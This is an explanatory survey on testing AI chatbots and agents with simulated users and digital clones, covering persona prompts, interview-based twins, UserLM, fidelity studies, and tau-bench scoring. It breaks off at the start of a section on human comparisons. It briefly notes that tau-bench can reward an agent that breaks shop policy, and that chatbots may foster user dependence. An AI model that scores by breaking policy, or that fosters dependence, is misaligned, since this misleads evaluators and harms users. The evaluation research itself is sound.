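# Digital clones of users and operators for testing AI systems

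## What digital clones are and how a test with them runs

In AI testing, a digital clone is a computer model that stands in for a person. It may ask a chatbot for help, try to trick it, or supervise a machine that an AI system controls. The AI system being tested, called the target system, responds to the clone as it would to a person, and testers study its behavior. The clone is usually a language model given written instructions about whom to play.

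Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website. One of its customers, Walter, is 71, has a sore knee and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Ibuprofen is an obvious choice for a sore knee, but taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Walter doesn't know this and won't mention the warfarin unless somebody asks. To find out how often the chatbot would recommend ibuprofen to people like him, the chain can launch it to real customers, or it can first have a language model play Walter and a few thousand other customers in test conversations.

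### Kinds of clone

The description of Walter above is a persona, a written account of someone's traits, goals and situation. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a project that has compiled 8.3 billion personas, reserves the term "persona agent" for a persona that a model acts out. If the model plays a user but doesn't copy a particular person, the result is a simulated user, which *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "user proxy".

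An individual clone is built from one real person's data, such as interviews, survey answers or old messages, and is meant to act as that person would. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reserves "clone" and "digital twin" for this kind of model and uses "persona" for models of groups. It also distinguishes a clone from a personalised assistant, which adapts to its owner's preferences but isn't meant to act as the owner would.

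Other papers use these terms more loosely. In *Habermolt* (2026), a digital twin can model either an individual or a population. Brooke (2025), in *Clones in the Machine*, discusses "digital clones" of more than 10,000 social media users, which researchers made to study how misinformation spreads rather than to test a chatbot. At the British bank NatWest, Iglesias, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, build "digital twins" from real customers' transcripts and transactions, then make some of them angry or confused to see how a chatbot handles them. The angry version is no longer a prediction of what that customer would do. Readers therefore learn little from a study's label, and it is better to ask whether the researchers simulated an invented persona, a type of user, or a particular individual. Success at one doesn't carry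 over to another, because a set of clones can be right about pharmacy customers in general and still be wrong about each individual customer.

Clones can also stand in for operators, the people who run or supervise an AI system or the machine it controls. An example is a pharmacist who reads the chatbot's draft answers and can stop them. The chain can use a clone of that pharmacist to test whether a supervising pharmacist would catch the ibuprofen advice. Some AI companies instead use "operator" for the business that configures an AI system and offers it to users, here the pharmacy chain. "Deployer" is a clearer word for that business.

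In everyday use, "digital cloning" often means faking a voice or a face. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) separates deepfakes, which mimic how a person looks and sounds, from clones that learn from a person's data and respond to new input as the person would. A deepfake of Walter could have his exact voice and still say whatever its maker typed, whereas a clone for testing has to leave out the warfarin when Walter would and doesn't need his voice.

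### One test, turn by turn

1. The tester chooses a profile. Walter's holds his goal (something for the knee), the facts he knows (his age, the warfarin) and his manner (short messages, volunteers little). It helps to keep the manner separate from the rest. In the 2026 round of iKAT, a shared evaluation of search assistants that *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026) describes, variants of a simulated user had the same need and the same profile and differed only in things like patience or language proficiency. A drop in score then points to the manner.
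2. The clone writes the first message. The commonest method, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), is to instruct a language model to role-play a human user and to avoid being too detailed. One variant borrows the opening from a real user and leaves only the later turns to the model. Walter's clone asks what is good for a sore knee.
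3. The target system answers, perhaps after looking something up.
4. The clone reads the answer and writes again. Iglesias and colleagues express this step as $r_t = g(q_t, s, h, p)$. At turn $t$ the clone $g$ produces a reply $r_t$ from the chatbot's last message $q_t$, the standing instructions $s$, the customer's history $h$ and an optional personality setting $p$. Holding $h$ fixed while changing $p$ gives the same customer in a different mood.
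5. The two go back and forth until Walter has his answer, gives up or reaches a limit. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use conversations of six turns.
6. A rule or a judge model scores the transcript. A rule might check whether the chatbot named ibuprofen before it asked about other medicines; τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and shop customers, checks the state of a database at the end. A judge model is a language model that reads the transcript against a written criterion.

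The judge can also score replies during the conversation. In iKAT, it scores every reply from 0 to 5, and when a reply falls below the threshold, the simulated user gives feedback and rephrases. With or without this step, testers run the loop over many profiles, ideally several times for each, because both models can answer differently on a second run.

### What the test estimates, and where error enters

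The pharmacy chain wants a rate: how often a conversation ends in bad advice, averaged over the people who will actually use the chatbot. Write $P$ for that population and $h(x)$ for the probability that a conversation with person $x$ ends badly. The quantity is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)].$$

The test replaces every part of this. Its profiles come from some other distribution $Q$. Conversations with the clone of $x$ end badly with probability $\tilde h(x)$, and the scorer marks them as bad with probability $\hat h(x)$. With enough runs the result settles at $\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat h]$, and its distance from the truth splits into three parts:

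$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat h] - R = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathbb{E}_P[h]}_{\text{whom the clones represent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde h - h]}_{\text{how they behave}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat h - \tilde h]}_{\text{how the outcome is scored}}.$$

Suppose 5% of the customers who ask about pain take warfarin, and the chatbot gives bad advice to 40% of them and to nobody else. The true rate of bad advice is then 2%. The testers, worried about Walter, put 20% of their clones on warfarin, so they would see a rate of 8% if the clones behaved exactly like real customers. But the clones mention the warfarin unasked more often than real customers would, so only 12.5% of the clones on warfarin get bad advice, and the rate falls to 2.5%. The judge then misses one bad conversation in five, which brings the measured rate down to 2%. This matches the true rate only because the errors in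 the mix of clones, their behavior and the judging cancel out, and they may not cancel for the next version of the chatbot.

More runs don't help with any of this. Hut and Masoero (2026) make this point in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different customers. They separate the simulator's own error from the error of simulating only a sample of customers, and adding clones reduces only the sampling error. On 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop, with 1,000 clones each, their uncorrected simulator systematically exaggerated the effects. They measured the outcome directly from the clones' clicks, so their results had no added error from a judge, which a test for harmful advice usually needs.

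The first term is whom the clones represent. Oversampling Walters is harmless if the testers know his real share of customers and weight the results back to it. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) presents evidence of a less obvious problem, which is that a simulated user's unstated attributes can shift with the condition under test. For example, a chatbot with a more clinical tone might turn Walter's clone into a better-informed patient, so that the two versions of the chatbot would have met different customers. Spelling out the relevant attributes in the persona substantially reduced this drift. Testers who don't trust the absolute numbers often rely on comparisons instead, hoping that an error common to both sides will cancel out. *Wrong Together* (2026) acknowledges that, in simulated surveys, a difference between groups may cancel part of a shared error, but drift between conditions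 is an error that the two sides don't share.

Hathidara and colleagues report that a model simply told to act as a user often writes wordy, over-cooperative messages. That would undermine the test with Walter, which depends entirely on what he doesn't say. Iglesias and colleagues found that their bank customers' twins were close to the originals on four of five personality traits but scored too low on neuroticism. They attribute this to language models being polite, whereas people with a complaint are frustrated. Li and colleagues checked whether clones act out the traits in their personas and found that they did in 366 of 400 trials. This is good evidence that clones follow their personas, but not that people with those traits behave the same way. Li and colleagues themselves warn that fluent or plausible responses don't establish this. Agreement from another model doesn't establish it either,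 because, as *Wrong Together* argues, models may agree on an answer when they share the same mistake.

Even a small scoring error can distort the result when the bad outcome is rare. If one conversation in fifty is bad, a judge that wrongly flags one in fifty good conversations will roughly double the measured rate. In ImpactBench, the majority of expert raters agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

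### Why testers want clones anyway

Li and colleagues point out that a study with people may take weeks of recruiting and scheduling, while parallel runs with clones can return first results within hours. After every change to the product, testers can run the same simulated customers again, whereas real people would remember the last version. Testers can also keep the chatbot the same and compare groups of users, including groups so small that an ordinary trial would include few of their members. Iglesias and colleagues were mainly concerned with speed, because developers keep rewording a chatbot's instructions, and small human trials with manual review are too slow and costly to repeat for each revision.

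Li and colleagues add that even imperfect simulated users can be useful, because a diverse group of them exposes odd cases before launch. This argument is convincing for finding faults but much less so for measuring how often they occur. If the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a clone that has just mentioned warfarin, the chain has a fault to fix, even if the clone is unlike a real pensioner. But testers can say that 2% of customers will get such advice only if all three error terms are small, or at least known.

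There are also tests that nobody should run on people. The chain can't recruit 500 patients on warfarin and wait to see which of them the chatbot advises badly. Nor should anyone run such a test on a user in a suicidal crisis or a child who talks to an AI companion every night. In these cases the realistic alternative to a clone is often no test before launch, so a clone doesn't have to meet as high a standard to be worth using.

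### Harms that one answer cannot show

Clones also make it possible to test whole conversations. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, observe that most safety tests grade a single reply to a single prompt. They argue that this misses interaction harms, meaning changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that build up through repeated use. A slight bias may do little harm in one hiring decision but a good deal over a hundred. Warm replies that are harmless individually can lead someone to depend on a chatbot and, for example, put off getting professional help. Some behaviour doesn't appear in the first reply. For example, models have expressed humanlike desires only after a few turns.

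Walter could come to harm this way even if none of the chatbot's answers is bad. He asks about his knee every week, the chatbot suggests something reasonable and safe each time, and by the second month he has given up on seeing a doctor. A test that grades each reply separately would pass all of them.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues make the same argument for ImpactBench and cite an experiment in which 15 leading language models did about 39% worse, on average, when they received instructions over several turns instead of all at once. They note that the experiment measured task performance, not harm to people. It still shows that a model's first answer can be a poor guide to its later ones.

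The argument establishes that single-answer tests leave something out, but not that clones supply it. Six turns are enough to catch behavior that emerges late in a conversation, but not to reproduce months of daily use. A clone also can't become dependent on a chatbot; it can only write as if it had. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that finding manipulative language in a transcript doesn't show that the language influenced anyone, and that only evidence about people can show this. A clone test can show what the target system does over a long conversation, but researchers have to study people to learn how that affects Walter.

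### Simulated users before language models

Simulated users predate language models. They were first used with dialogue systems, such as those that book a table or a train, because developers needed more practice conversations than people would sit through. Eckert and colleagues in 1997 and Levin and colleagues in 2000 learned the user's behaviour from recorded dialogues, while Schatzmann and Young's agenda-based simulator relied on rules. As *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes it, each run starts from a random goal hidden from the dialogue system, and an agenda keeps track of the conversation and the user's state of mind from turn to turn. Later simulators used neural networks that, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), generate the user's next utterance from the conversation so far and the goal. *Limitations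 of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that writing agenda-based simulators takes knowledge of the domain, while neural ones need plenty of data and are harder to interpret. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* had already named the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training dialogue systems this way. Language models removed most of the labour, since a paragraph of instructions now replaces a rulebook. But developers train these models to be good assistants, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) traces much of their weakness as simulated users to that training: they flatter, vary too little, and drift out of character as the conversation goes on. Naous and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, found that better assistants make worse simulators.

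## Building a clone and checking it against its original

A clone can reflect only what its builders put into it. They may have a paragraph about Walter, his answers to 500 survey questions, or a two-hour interview with him. They can also train a model on other people's chats, which teaches it how users write but nothing about Walter. They then have to check the clone against the person, and two large attempts to do this reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

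### Persona prompts

The easiest way to build a clone is to write a persona in the model's prompt, as with Walter's clone so far. This needs no data from any real person, and because the model itself doesn't change, the same model can play any number of customers.

Testers who need thousands of personas can draw them from a collection. Li and colleagues' MatrAIx describes its 8.3 billion personas with the same set of categories, so testers can choose the mix they want. Some of the records draw on real people, using sources that include Wikipedia biographies, Amazon review histories, a survey of software developers and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The collection has about as many personas as there are people alive, but it isn't a census, and people who write Amazon reviews or have Wikipedia biographies aren't a random sample of pharmacy customers.

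A persona also leaves out most of a person. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) argues that attributes like age and occupation are only indirect cues to behavior, so the model fills the gaps with assumptions that may be stereotypes. For example, Walter's persona doesn't specify whether he would trust a chatbot over his daughter, so the model will fill in an answer, probably the same one it would use for any 71-year-old.

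### Survey records and interviews

Builders can base a clone on a real person's answers instead of guesses. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset made for this purpose. In four rounds, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions, taking 2.42 hours on average. The questions cover personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known decision-making experiments and what people would pay for products. To build a clone, researchers put one person's questions and answers in the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model predicts that person's answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used about 128,000 characters per person, the length of a short book. A summary a tenth as long worked about equally well.

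Few testers can ask their users 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead builds clones from existing socio-economic surveys about work, family, household equipment and use of time. It treats these clones as lossy copies that only need to be close enough to be useful.

An interview can pick up things that questionnaires don't cover. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked everyone the same main questions, beginning with their life story, and improvised follow-ups. The transcript, with an average of 6,491 words from each participant, replaces the survey record in the prompt. The model can read some answers directly from the transcript but has to infer others, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor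 at work. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions they tested and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

Much of the interview was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they reduced the transcript to bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, it was 68.7%. So the clone gained mostly from facts about the person. Those are enough to predict survey answers, but a clone that chats with a pharmacy bot also has to write like Walter. A survey test measures only decision fidelity, which is how closely a clone's choices match the person's, and not communicative fidelity, which is how closely it talks like the person.

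### Models trained on the user's side of conversations

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, UserLM, to write the user's half of a conversation as a real user would. They trained it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates, they had 384,336 English conversations and used about 344,000 for training. Before training, GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details.

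A conversation with $K$ turns gives $K+1$ training examples. In the first, the model gets only the summary and must write the user's opening message. For later messages, it also gets the conversation so far. The final example trains it to output an end marker after the assistant's last answer, because real users usually just stop writing. To use the trained model, a tester supplies a summary and gets back the user's next message or the end marker.

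Without a summary, testers can't steer the model toward the task they want to study, but if the summary contains everything the user will say, the model just repeats it.

Naous and colleagues checked the result with perplexity, a measure of how surprising real users' messages are to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

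A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard for the model as picking among seven equally likely ones. On PRISM, a set of conversations from outside the training data, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM scored 7.42, while an assistant model of the same size scored 36.29 when told to play the user. UserLM's opening messages were also about as varied as those of real people, while GPT-4o's were much less varied. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. This fits the earlier finding that good assistants make poor simulated users.

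Perplexity tests wording, though, and it tests wording across a whole population. UserLM has no slot for Walter's history. The summary says what he wants and not who he is, so the model will sound like somebody with a sore knee, but the warfarin and his silence about it have to come from somewhere else. (Assistants also solve fewer tasks when UserLM plays the user, which bears on tests with simulated customers.)

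Some builders therefore combine a persona with training. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 72,296 recorded marketing calls for financial products such as loans. A language model extracted a profile from each call, listing the customer's age range, income, manner of speaking and apparent personality. The simulator learned to produce the customer's next words from this profile, the product and the call so far. At each turn, it also samples a topic based on how often real customers moved from one group of topics to another. A final round of training rewarded it for sounding natural and matching its profile.

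The resulting simulator sounded more like a person on the phone and followed its profile more closely than the other simulators in the comparison. But the profile is a model's guess based on one phone call, so a simulator rewarded for matching it may still misrepresent the customer.

### Descriptions that a model learns to write

Mehri and colleagues took up this problem in October 2026. They left the simulator alone and trained the model that writes the description. This model, the generator, reads a real conversation and produces a user representation in two parts,

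$$r = (t, b),$$

where $t$ is what the user wanted in this conversation and $b$ is how the user tends to behave in any conversation. A simulator then plays the user from $r$ in a new conversation with an assistant. A judge model compares the simulated user with the real one and writes down where the simulation went wrong. The generator revises its description in light of these comments, and training teaches it to write the revised version at the first attempt. Afterwards, a single conversation goes in and a description of about 200 words comes out. Since the task and the behavior are separate, a tester can give the same user a new task.

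The judge scored how well simulated users matched real ones from 1 to 10, on 700 conversations that included some from simulated users. Descriptions by the untrained generator, a small model, averaged 3.41 and those by GPT-5.5 averaged 3.90. The trained generator, UserRepGen-4B, reached 4.95, which is a clear improvement but still in the middle of the scale. Before training, the descriptions relied on labels like "goal-oriented". Afterwards they more often said what the user doesn't do, which is the kind of instruction Walter's clone needs. An example is that the user doesn't state all his requirements at the start but adds them one at a time.

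Mehri and colleagues also tested whether the behavior part captures anything personal. For 147 people with at least two conversations each, they tried to reproduce one conversation using a behavior description drawn from a different conversation, either the same person's or a stranger's. A stranger's description helped a good deal compared with none, and the same person's helped modestly more. So a large part of the benefit comes from making the simulator act like a user instead of an assistant, and a smaller part from making it act like that particular user. The descriptions do contain some personal information, because they helped a model pick out which of four conversations came from the same person. It was right 51% of the time, against 44% when it read the full conversations and 25% by chance.

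### Normalised accuracy

To check an individual clone, researchers usually ask the person and the clone the same questions and count how often they agree. Perfect agreement isn't a sensible target, because people don't agree with themselves. If the pharmacy chain asks Walter today how much he trusts chatbots and asks again in two weeks, he may give a different answer. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

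$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{\text{clone}}}{A_{\text{self}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{clone}}$ is how accurately the clone predicts the person's answers, and $A_{\text{self}}$ is how well the person's answers on a second occasion match those from the first. A value of 1 means the clone predicts Walter's answers as accurately as Walter reproduces them.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, provide a case to work through. They gave 54 people questionnaires and interviews about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and turned the results into 1,742 test items. Most of these items ask how a person's opinion would shift in a new situation, for instance if surveillance footage were available for only two days. The most accurate model on these items, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 68.61% right. People who answered the same questions again after two weeks matched themselves 85.66% of the time. This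 gives

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{0.6861}{0.8566} \approx 0.80.$$

A rule that always gives the most common answer gets 58.18% right, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.68 without any information about the individual, so a ratio of 0.80 doesn't mean that a clone is 80% of the way to a perfect copy. The scoring is also lenient, because a prediction within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale counts as correct. The ratio is uncertain too, since only 13 people supplied the retest data. The 95% interval for their consistency runs from about 81% to 90%, which alone moves the ratio between 0.76 and 0.85.

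A more telling number is how much of the distance between such a baseline and the person's own consistency the clone covers:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{clone}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{base}}} = \frac{68.61 - 58.18}{85.66 - 58.18} \approx 0.38.$$

Both numbers describe the same clone. A tester who reports 0.80 should report the baseline too.

The models tested in HugAgent tended to err by predicting that people's opinions would stay the same. On the healthcare items, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's view would change only 49% of the time, but when it detected a change, it got the direction right in 89% of cases. This tendency is a problem for chatbot tests because testers often want to know whether a conversation will change what someone thinks or does.

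Li and colleagues then varied what GPT-4o could read about each person. With the person's own interview on the topic, it predicted 63.11% of the shifts in opinion. With the same person's interview on a different topic, accuracy fell to 44.64%, close to the 39.83% it reached with demographic data alone. Somebody else's interview on the right topic gave 39.30%. Knowing what someone thinks about zoning apparently helps little in predicting what they think about healthcare. The study is small and covers three policy questions, but this result helps reconcile two much larger studies.

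### The study of 1,000 people

Park and colleagues' paper first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its main result was that clones built from two-hour interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. According to Peng and colleagues, Simile, a startup based on the work, has raised $100 million.

Peng and colleagues object that the data aren't public and that outsiders couldn't tell how far the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. If someone tells the interviewer how they voted, a clone can repeat that answer without simulating anything. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, rerun the clones with Claude Opus 5.5 and described their check for overlap. They compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar. They also compared different kinds of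 input on the remaining questions. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no clone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic data | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
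| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Clones built from a persona prompt, a paragraph each participant wrote about themselves, did no better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Clones built from richer records did clearly better. With interview and survey combined, $G$ is about 0.67 when the baseline is the most common answer. The same model produced all the simulated answers, so the improvement must come from the data.

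It didn't extend to every kind of behavior. Participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of the clones' choices was 0.27 with demographic data and 0.29 with interview and survey combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value but not how they act when there is something to gain. Walter, too, may tell an interviewer that he is careful with his pills when he isn't.

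Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another company that simulates populations. The study's design and data collection came before either company, and the revision after both. This is a reason to want an independent test rather than to dismiss the result. (Participants consented only to academic use of their data, which limits who can run one.)

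### The Funhouse Mirrors study

Peng and colleagues ran their own test with Twin-2K-500, whose creators overlap with their team, and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2026. An earlier evaluation of those clones had given encouraging results, with an accuracy of about 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88 on questions withheld from the clones, but it hadn't compared them with simpler personas. So Peng and colleagues invited the original participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. Each clone had its original's answers to over 500 earlier questions and received the same new questions as the person.

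For a person's answer $h$ and the clone's answer $c$, accuracy in this study is

$$1 - \frac{|h - c|}{\text{range of the scale}},$$

averaged over people and outcomes. If Walter answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his clone answers 6, the clone scores $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. The team also computed, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their clones' answers. This shows whether the clones of people with high answers also tend to give high answers.

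| What the clone received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic data only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no clone | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Clones built from hundreds of answers about a person had an accuracy of 0.748, only 0.002 higher than clones built from 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* describes the clones as only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona. The full record did improve the correlation, but 0.20 is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

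Clones can score high on accuracy and low on correlation, or the reverse, because the two measure different things. Suppose five customers of a pharmacy chain rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they are to mention their other medicines without being asked, and the chain has two sets of clones of them.

| | Walter | Ana | Ben | Carol | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | | |
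| First set of clones | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Second set of clones | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

Every clone in the table is off by one point, so both sets have the same accuracy. The first set stays near the middle of the real answers and doesn't show which customers are more forthcoming than others. The second set is too low for everybody but ranks the customers perfectly. When people's answers lie close together, as they often do, a clone can score well on accuracy by giving a typical answer. Something similar happened with one of the real outcomes, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

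Dividing the clones' accuracy by people's own consistency wouldn't have exposed the problem. The earlier figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that participants' consistency was about 0.82. If the same held for the new questions, normalised accuracy would be about 0.91 for clones with the full record, 0.90 for clones with no personal data, and 0.77 for random answers.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for regularities in the clones' errors and describe five.

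1. Insufficient individuation: the clones were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a clone with a full record was on average 0.175 away from a clone with no personal data, but 0.252 away from its own original.
2. Stereotyping: clones with full records were closer still to clones with only demographic data, at a distance of 0.132. They seem to have used the age, sex and politics in the record more than the hundreds of other answers.
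3. Representation bias: the clones were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. They also did worse for people whose political views or religious habits weren't moderate.
4. Ideological bias: the clones thought better of both people and technology than their originals did. They were more willing to trust others, more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising.
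5. Hyper-rationality: the clones knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with a correct answer they tended to be right where people were not.

Hyper-rationality is probably the most damaging of these for the pharmacy chain. The model that plays Walter was almost certainly trained on text that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but the test depends on Walter not knowing this. A clone biased in favor of technology would also accept a chatbot's advice too readily. If clones are least accurate for people with little education, they may poorly imitate the customers who most need the chatbot to ask the right question.

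The study also gives a reason to distrust checks that rely only on famous experiments, because the model may be recalling the published results. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The clones showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic.

Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best configuration reached a correlation of only 0.232. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1, their standard choice. Part of the limit seems to come from the records. The team also trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using some participants' full records and their answers to the new question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its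 correlation stayed below 0.29. No method in the comparison predicted well, which suggests that these 500 answers contain little information about how someone will respond to an unrelated new question.

In the same comparison, the statistical model needed answers from about 180 people to match the clones' correlation, while the clones needed none. That makes clones a useful start for testers with a question that nobody has been asked yet. They are less reliable for estimating averages, since their mean answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human mean, which the team compares to the error from asking ten people.

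### Why the two studies differ, and what each supports

Park and colleagues found that rich personal data raised their clones' accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%, but Peng and colleagues found that it raised accuracy only from 0.746 to 0.748.

I think the distance between the personal data and the questions explains most of this. That fits HugAgent, where an interview on another topic lost most of its value. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics, family and work, and a life-story interview covers much of the same ground. Park and colleagues say that survey answers may predict attitudes well because this is "like predicting like". In the Funhouse Mirrors study, the clones had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms from personality tests and pricing questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the economic games were furthest from what people had talked about, and the personal data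 didn't help there either.

The measures differ as well. On the General Social Survey, a clone had to pick the same answer as the person, and random guessing got 35% right. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so random answers already scored 0.629, leaving less room for personal data to show an effect. The correlations aren't comparable either. Peng and colleagues computed them across people for each question, and they point out that the 2024 paper computed them across questions for each person. If nearly everyone supports one policy and opposes another, a clone of the average American will correlate well with Walter across questions without capturing how he differs from Ana.

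Park and colleagues' current figures also come from a much newer model, and they report that clones given both interview and survey data overcome some of the distortions. These clones agreed with their originals 73% of the time and with an impersonal clone 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues had found more agreement with the impersonal clone. Accuracy varied by income and education no more than people's own consistency did. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed about half of the gap between demographic clones and real people. But hyper-rationality didn't improve at all, and the clones still exaggerated the effects of five psychological experiments by a median factor of 4.9. It is hard to say how much of these better results would hold on other topics until someone runs the newer model on the 164 outcomes.

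Given Park and colleagues' results, a tester whose interviews cover the topic of the test can reasonably claim to predict many of a person's stated attitudes nearly as well as the person's own earlier answers would. For a new topic, the Funhouse Mirrors study supports a much weaker claim, that clones can predict to a modest degree who will answer higher and who lower. It gives no reason to think that a long record predicts someone's actual answer better than a few demographic facts do. A pharmacy chain that has only general survey data about its customers might as well save money by using demographic personas, as long as it doesn't call them copies of particular customers.

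Neither study had clones hold a conversation. The participants answered questions and played games, whereas Walter has to decide in the middle of a chat whether to mention his warfarin. If the chain wants to call its model a clone of Walter, it has to compare the two in such conversations. It would also need to know how consistently Walter behaves from one chat to the next, and how closely a persona with only his age and sex would match him.

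## Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

Researchers have compared people and clones in customer service by giving both the same errand and having them talk to the same AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The two largest comparisons below take their errands from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra.

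### How τ-bench works

Each τ-bench task includes an instruction for the simulated customer and a record of the correct database changes, both hidden from the agent. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. GPT-4 played her in the original benchmark.

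The agent gets the shop's written policy and a set of tools that read or change the database, which holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools enforce some of the rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself. The customer sees its messages but not its use of the tools, and ends the conversation with a stop marker. A program then computes the reward

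$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained the required information. For Mei Davis, the agent must return the bottle, refund the right credit card, change nothing else, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. A reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that the agent could still get a 1 if it broke the policy by returning the bottle without asking her to confirm.

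This scoring works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks, revised the instructions and ran them again until they found no ambiguity. They ended up with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with instructions that specify exactly what each customer wants.

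A shop also cares whether the agent succeeds every time. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that $k$ runs would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 0.75 for $k=1$ but only $15/70 \approx 0.21$ for $k=4$. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. The task and the database stay the same between runs, so the variation comes from how the two models happen to word their messages. Real customers with the same errand would probably vary more.

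*T1-Bench* (2026) extends the design to more service domains. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as people do during technical support.

### The same errands with real people

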